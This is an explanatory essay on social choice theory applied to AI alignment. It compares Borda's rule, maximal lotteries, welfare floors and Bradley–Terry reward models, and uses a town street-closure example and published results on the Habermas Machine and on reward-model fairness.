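| Search looking four steps ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, same model | 9.67 |
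| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

The Habermas Machine drafts statements for a group and revises them using members' critiques and votes. Its low placing is weak evidence that people would like its statements less, because the searches were designed to find statements with low perplexity under the same model that later did the scoring, and a different model wrote the original Habermas Machine statements.

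No participant rated the new statements. In a separate test, Blair and Larson compared the model's scores with the ratings that 42 people gave five statements about abortion. The correlation was positive but fairly low, and it rose when the model saw more of each person's opinion. Perplexity may also be higher for someone who expresses ordinary views in unusual words. Taking the minimum would then give that person the most influence, even if others were less satisfied.

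### Floors under the mean

A group can also maximise the mean among options that leave everyone above a minimum level. If the town set this minimum at 0.3, it would have to close the street in the first case, because leaving it open keeps Ana at 0.2. In the second case it would have to leave the street open, because closing it would put Chloe at 0.1.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied floors using real choices from four domains: allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, the Moral Machine's dilemmas and responses from language models. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature of an option, then used these weights to calculate how well every participant would fare under different decision rules. A person's welfare was 0 if the rule served them no better than picking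 options at random.

They prove that a floor works like extra weight. The best policy that respects the floors also maximizes a weighted mean in which only people who would otherwise fall below their floor can receive more than their original weight. Setting every floor at the highest achievable minimum gives a maximin policy.

The data on language models covered 2,387 people. Maximising the mean left some of them worse off than random choice would. Training on pooled comparisons did too, as did a random dictatorship, which lets one randomly chosen person decide. Floors prevented this by design but lowered the mean, and stricter floors lowered it more. This reduction was due to a small number of people whose floors affected the policy.

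Under random dictatorship, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, but total welfare is lower than under the best policy. The size of this loss can vary widely between domains.

| Domain | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. When most people want the same thing, a randomly chosen person will usually choose it too.

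A floor at 0 has a practical advantage over the product and the minimum because it requires only knowing whether each person does better than under random choice, so nobody has to compare Ana's units or levels with Chloe's. The group can always meet the floor by choosing at random. Maximising the mean above the floor still requires comparable units. Here the units came from choices, so someone who answers more consistently can appear to have more at stake.

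Welfare here also means agreement with a participant's own judgements. In the kidney data, a floor therefore protects the respondents who disagree most with the policy, and it may do nothing for the sickest patient.

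## Voting rules that use only the direction of each preference

A town that distrusts all comparisons of preference strength between people can ignore the size of each score and keep only its sign. The result then stays the same if Chloe halves her scores or multiplies them by ten.

Doubling one person's rewards can change which behaviour has the highest total across people, but it doesn't change that person's order of preference. We can't learn the right scale by watching people, because someone with doubled rewards would act the same way. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses these facts to argue for voting when people want a system to behave in different ways.

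The cost is that Chloe's vote counts the same whether closing the street would be a nuisance or cost her her livelihood.

### Majorities, points and lotteries

With two options, the town can add up the signs, and the street stays open by two votes to one. With more options, majority rule picks the one that beats each of the others head to head, called the Condorcet winner, if there is one. The residents have none, because their majority preferences over the open street, weekend closing and full closure form a cycle.

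Borda's rule gets round this by averaging. If $M(x,y)$ is the majority margin of $x$ over $y$ and there are $k$ options, the score of $x$ is its mean margin against all the others:

$$B(x)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{y\neq x}M(x,y).$$

When everyone ranks the options without ties, this rule gives the same order as awarding points for each place on the ballot. In the town, each option wins once and loses once by the same margin, so all three tie.

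A maximal lottery gives each option $x$ a probability $p(x)$ such that no option beats the lottery on average:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y)\ge 0\quad\text{for every }y.$$

A maximal lottery picks an option at random, using probabilities that are optimal in a two-player game. Each player secretly names an option, and the player whose option more people prefer wins the margin from the other. For the town, this game is equivalent to rock, paper, scissors, so the lottery gives each option a probability of one-third. If there were a Condorcet winner, it would get all the probability.

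The rules give different results in Brandl and Brandt's budget example. Four parties each propose a way to divide spending between education, transport, health and the military. Of the 100 delegates, 25 rank the proposals A, B, C, D; 20 rank them B, A, C, D; 45 rank them C, A, D, B; and 10 rank them D, B, C, A. The table gives each proposal's margin, in votes, over the proposal at the top of the column.

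| | A | B | C | D | Total | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | +40 | −10 | +80 | **+110** | 1/6 |
| B | −40 | | +10 | −10 | −40 | 1/6 |
| C | +10 | −10 | | +80 | +80 | **2/3** |
| D | −80 | +10 | −80 | | −150 | 0 |

Borda's rule picks A, although 55 delegates prefer C to A. A has a higher Borda total than C because A beats B by 40 votes, while C loses to B by 10. The lottery gives C the highest probability because only B beats C, and B loses heavily to A. Against A, the chance of drawing B contributes an average loss of 40/6 votes and the chance of drawing C contributes an equal gain, so the lottery ties with A. It also ties with B and C, and beats D by 65 votes.

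A majority would prefer some other proposal to whichever one the draw selected, so the delegates would have to agree in advance to accept the result. With a budget, they can avoid a draw by blending the proposals, weighting each by its probability in the draw. That gives 25 per cent to education, 26.7 to transport, 30 to health and 18.3 to the military.

Withdrawing D, which has no chance in the lottery, leaves the lottery unchanged. But withdrawing B makes C a Condorcet winner, so C gets all the probability. C also replaces A as the Borda winner, with 90 points to A's 70. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lists another attraction of maximal lotteries: if the same lottery is maximal for two people separately, it is still maximal when they vote together.

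Maximal lotteries do not protect a permanent minority, however. If the same 51 per cent of a town always agree, their favourite is the Condorcet winner and is chosen every time. Some other rules protect minorities using rankings alone. Alamdari and colleagues adapt a principle of Moulin's under which a group with a given share of the votes can veto roughly the same share of the options. Among the four budget proposals, the 45 delegates who rank B last could block B, and the 45 who rank D last could block D, leaving A and C.

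### Arrow's conditions with mixtures

Arrow's theorem requires the group to rank the options without cycles. Brandl and Brandt drop that requirement. They also let people and the group compare mixtures of options, such as lotteries or ways of dividing time or money. They keep the Pareto condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives and anonymity. They also assume that small changes to a mixture don't overturn a strict preference, and that if two mixtures are better than a third, so is any blend of the two. These assumptions guarantee that the group has a best mixture even when its preferences form a cycle.

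Brandl and Brandt then prove that, with at least four options and a sufficiently varied range of possible preferences, such a rule can exist only if each person prefers the mixture more likely to give the option they like better if one option were drawn from each. With at least five options, the only such rule adds up the signs of people's preferences. They call it pairwise utilitarianism, and its best mixtures are the maximal lotteries.

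Their example of a rule that breaks independence helps explain why the group has to ignore strength of preference. Suppose one person gives options A, B and C utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. The sum favours A over B by 1.33 to 1. If the first person's utility for B rises to 0.5, the sum favours B by 1.5 to 1.33. Yet both people still rank A and B as they did before, and under independence the group's choice between the two can depend only on those rankings. Allowing mixtures of A and B doesn't reveal strength either, because someone who prefers A to B just prefers whichever mixture contains more A.

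The theorem is only as convincing as its account of how people compare mixtures. It assumes that someone who ranks the budgets A, B, C, D from best to worst is indifferent between getting C for certain and an even chance of A or D. That is reasonable if C's value is midway between those of A and D, but not if D would be a catastrophe and C is nearly as good as A.

People's preferences over mixtures can also form a cycle even when they rank the options themselves consistently. Suppose someone with the same ranking compares three lotteries:

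- C for certain.
- A with probability 2/5, otherwise D.
- B with probability 3/5, otherwise D.

C beats the lottery over A and D with probability 3/5. That lottery beats the one over B and D with probability 10/25 and loses with probability 9/25. But the lottery over B and D beats C with probability 3/5, which completes a cycle. Brandl and Brandt defend such cycles and cite experiments by Butler and Pogrebna that found people with cyclic preferences. The experiments are some evidence that the assumption is realistic, but they don't show that a government should reason the same way.

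Applying the rule to budgets raises a further problem. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their assumptions rule out diminishing returns and departments whose work depends on one another. The town would have a similar problem if it rotated its three plans through the year to avoid a draw. Chloe objects to weekend closing because the rule keeps changing, so she might dislike the rotation more than any single plan.

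If people instead follow expected utility theory, a rule can meet the conditions only when each person sorts the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. If the group must also follow expected utility theory and there are at least four options, the only anonymous rule that then meets them is approval voting, which ranks options by how many people accept them.

### Reward models that count like Borda

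Developers of language models often pool many people's choices between pairs of responses to fit a reward model, which gives each response one score. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that these scores rank responses by Borda's rule.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Fitting raises the reward $r(y)$ if response $y$ wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if $y$ wins less often. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates match on average over the responses $z$ that people compare with $y$:

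$$\mathbb E_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb E_z\big[P(y\text{ over }z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is $y$'s average win rate, which is its Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-hand side depends on $y$ only through its reward and increases with that reward, so a response with a higher win rate has a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every response any score, but it doesn't require people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

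Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, if people always choose what they prefer, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across people, where each person's percentile is the share of responses they like less. Borda's rule therefore puts everyone on a common scale, but the scale measures rank. If someone only slightly prefers one response to another, the difference can still count for a lot when they rank many other responses between the two.

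Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 0.1 from reading about the grant and 20 per cent gain 1. Mentioning it raises mean utility by 0.12, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out.

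Borda's rule can miss the response with the highest mean utility even when a majority prefers that response to every other. Suppose three people give responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0, and two people give them 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The means are 0.60, 0.14 and 0.04, and in every pair most people prefer the response with the higher mean. But $a$ wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and $b$ wins 70 per cent, so $b$ gets the highest reward. $b$ beats $a$ under this rule only because the list includes $c$, which everyone likes less than $b$.

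Rewards and mean utilities rank responses the same way if people's departures from the mean are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving extreme preferences less weight can be an advantage, since catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. That is a fair point about fanatics, but the method also gives less weight to the strong preferences of students who need a grant.

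The "voters" can also be values. In a set of comparisons from Anthropic, people judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response above a safe one in 3.7 per cent of cases, compared with 52.4 per cent for the model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both.

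They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and judged responses by the bottom of that range. This cut the rate to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Judging a response by its worst plausible score suits values such as harmlessness better than using an average does.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks options by how many others they beat. In the budget example, A and C would tie with two wins each.

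### Near-copies

Borda scores depend on how many versions of an answer are on the list, and language models can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose C's supporters add four rewordings of it to the budget proposals. Delegates rank every version where they ranked C, and they split evenly between any two versions. A now loses to five versions by 10 votes each, so its total falls from 110 to 70. C ties with its copies and keeps its total of 80, so it wins. The supporters have duplicated an option, much as the town duplicated a value when it listed safety twice.

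Exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery in this way, because the five versions would share C's two-thirds. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies, however close, can still change it. If every delegate slightly preferred one of the rewordings, it would take the whole two-thirds and the original would get nothing. This also happens because the rule ignores strength, so a trivial preference counts as much as a serious one.

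Halpern and colleagues also describe a remedy for reward models, which treats responses as points in space and weights each one by how much of the space is closer to it than to any other response. Five versions of one answer then together get about as much weight as a single version would. But a developer still has to choose the measure of distance, which determines whether two answers count as versions of the same thing.

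### How much welfare a vote can lose

Gölz and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries achieve the best possible guarantee when each person makes only one comparison. At $\beta=5$, for example, the best option's mean utility is at most about 2.5 times the lottery's.

The number $\beta$ describes how reliably people choose what they prefer. When two options differ in utility by 1, the largest possible difference, a person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 99.3 per cent of the time if $\beta$ is 5.

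The proof for maximal lotteries uses the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest at zero. There its slope is $\beta/4$, while its average slope from 0 to 1 is $\beta\ell$, where $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. If $\bar u_L$ is the lottery's mean utility and $\bar u_*$ is the best option's, the lottery's win rate against the best option satisfies

$$P-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\Big(\tfrac14\,\bar u_L-\ell\,\bar u_*\Big).$$

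No option beats a maximal lottery on average, so the left-hand side is at least 0. The ratio $\bar u_*/\bar u_L$ is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$, which is about 2.5 at $\beta=5$ and close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large.

The proof for Borda's rule uses the curve's shape twice, so the guarantee it gives is the square of this figure, or about 6.4 at $\beta=5$. For large $\beta$, Borda's true worst case is between about $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$.

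These guarantees depend on people choosing inconsistently. Someone who picks $y$ over $z$ only 60 per cent of the time shows that the preference is mild, and pooled win rates retain some of that information. As $\beta$ grows, people almost always choose what they prefer, and the guarantees no longer put a useful limit on how much welfare either rule might lose. The same is true in the town if each resident always votes the same way.

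Developers also usually penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which can make the standard method much worse. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and nearly everyone gives responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1, but one person in 5,000 gives them 0, 1 and 0. Suppose also that almost all the comparisons involve $c$. Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to $c$, but $b$ loses slightly less often because of the minority, so it gets a higher reward than $a$. If the original model almost never produces $c$ and the penalty stops that from changing, training pushes the model towards $b$, even though the mean utility of $a$ is about 500 times higher.

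Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by applying maximal lotteries to the language model. It trains the model to produce responses that do as well as possible against those of any rival model, and in practice the rivals are versions of the same model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the guarantee for maximal lotteries still holds when both the model and its rival must stay near the original model. The lottery's other properties may not hold, since *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* notes that penalties like those used to keep a model near the original may change which conditions a method can satisfy.

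The same problem can affect public rankings of chatbots. Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, fits the same kind of scores to pooled votes. Gölz and colleagues show that the results can depend heavily on which pairs users see, and that for some patterns of comparison there is no limit on how much worse the top-ranked model could be than another. This worries them because Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

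### Models that overrule everyone

A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the response. That limits the rankings it can produce. Suppose a model scores the town's options by multiplying the days per week the street is closed (0, 2 or 7) by a fixed number. It can rank the options from fewest days to most or the reverse, but it cannot put weekend closing first, as Ben does.

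Borda's rule itself never overrules a preference that everyone shares, but a limited model can. Halpern and colleagues recount that Luise Ge and others proved in 2024 that this can happen under Bradley–Terry fitting and many similar methods when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the cause using an example with one person and three responses. The responses have two features, which the person weights at 0.5 and 1.

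| | Features | Person's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $b$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The fitted scores come from the best Bradley–Terry fit when the squares of the two weights must add up to 1. The weights are about 0.998 and 0.055, which puts $c$ below $b$ although the only person involved prefers $c$. The fit improves most when the model confidently predicts that $a$ beats the others, and this depends mainly on the first feature. The difference between $b$ and $c$ is so small that getting their order wrong barely worsens the fit. With several people, the weights need no explicit limit, because disagreement has a similar effect. Large weights produce confident predictions, and some people's choices will contradict them.

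Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. A breach of unanimity then means that a less helpful and more toxic response can receive the higher reward. They prove that this can still happen with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width if the size of their parameters is suitably limited.

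Unanimity holds for weighted sums if at least two voters differ and the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. A developer can rescale the lengths, but covering every direction evenly is hard when a language model has hundreds of features. Even when the data meet these conditions, the fitted rewards can contradict majorities that form a consistent ranking.

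Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, impose the conditions directly. They add a correction to each response's weighted sum, and look for the smallest total correction that ranks the preferred response higher in every unanimous pair. They require the same for majority preferences, after dropping enough of them to break any cycles. A solution always exists, because large enough corrections can produce any ranking. But a new response has no correction, so only the weighted sum is useful in practice. A second version therefore also penalises the weighted sum for the comparisons it gets wrong.

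They tested this on rankings collected for the Habermas Machine, where each person in a group of five ranked four statements. Using 500 questions at a time, they counted how often the weighted sum reversed a unanimous or majority preference.

| | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Second version | **1.4%** | **0.4%** | **1.7%** |

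These figures measure how well each method fits the rankings it was given, not how the weighted sums would rank new statements, and the second version is designed more directly for the measure in the table. The improvement on unanimous pairs is good under almost any view of fairness. Following majorities more closely is a less obvious gain, because a three-to-two majority wins however little the three care, so a chatbot trained on such rewards would still learn not to mention the grant.
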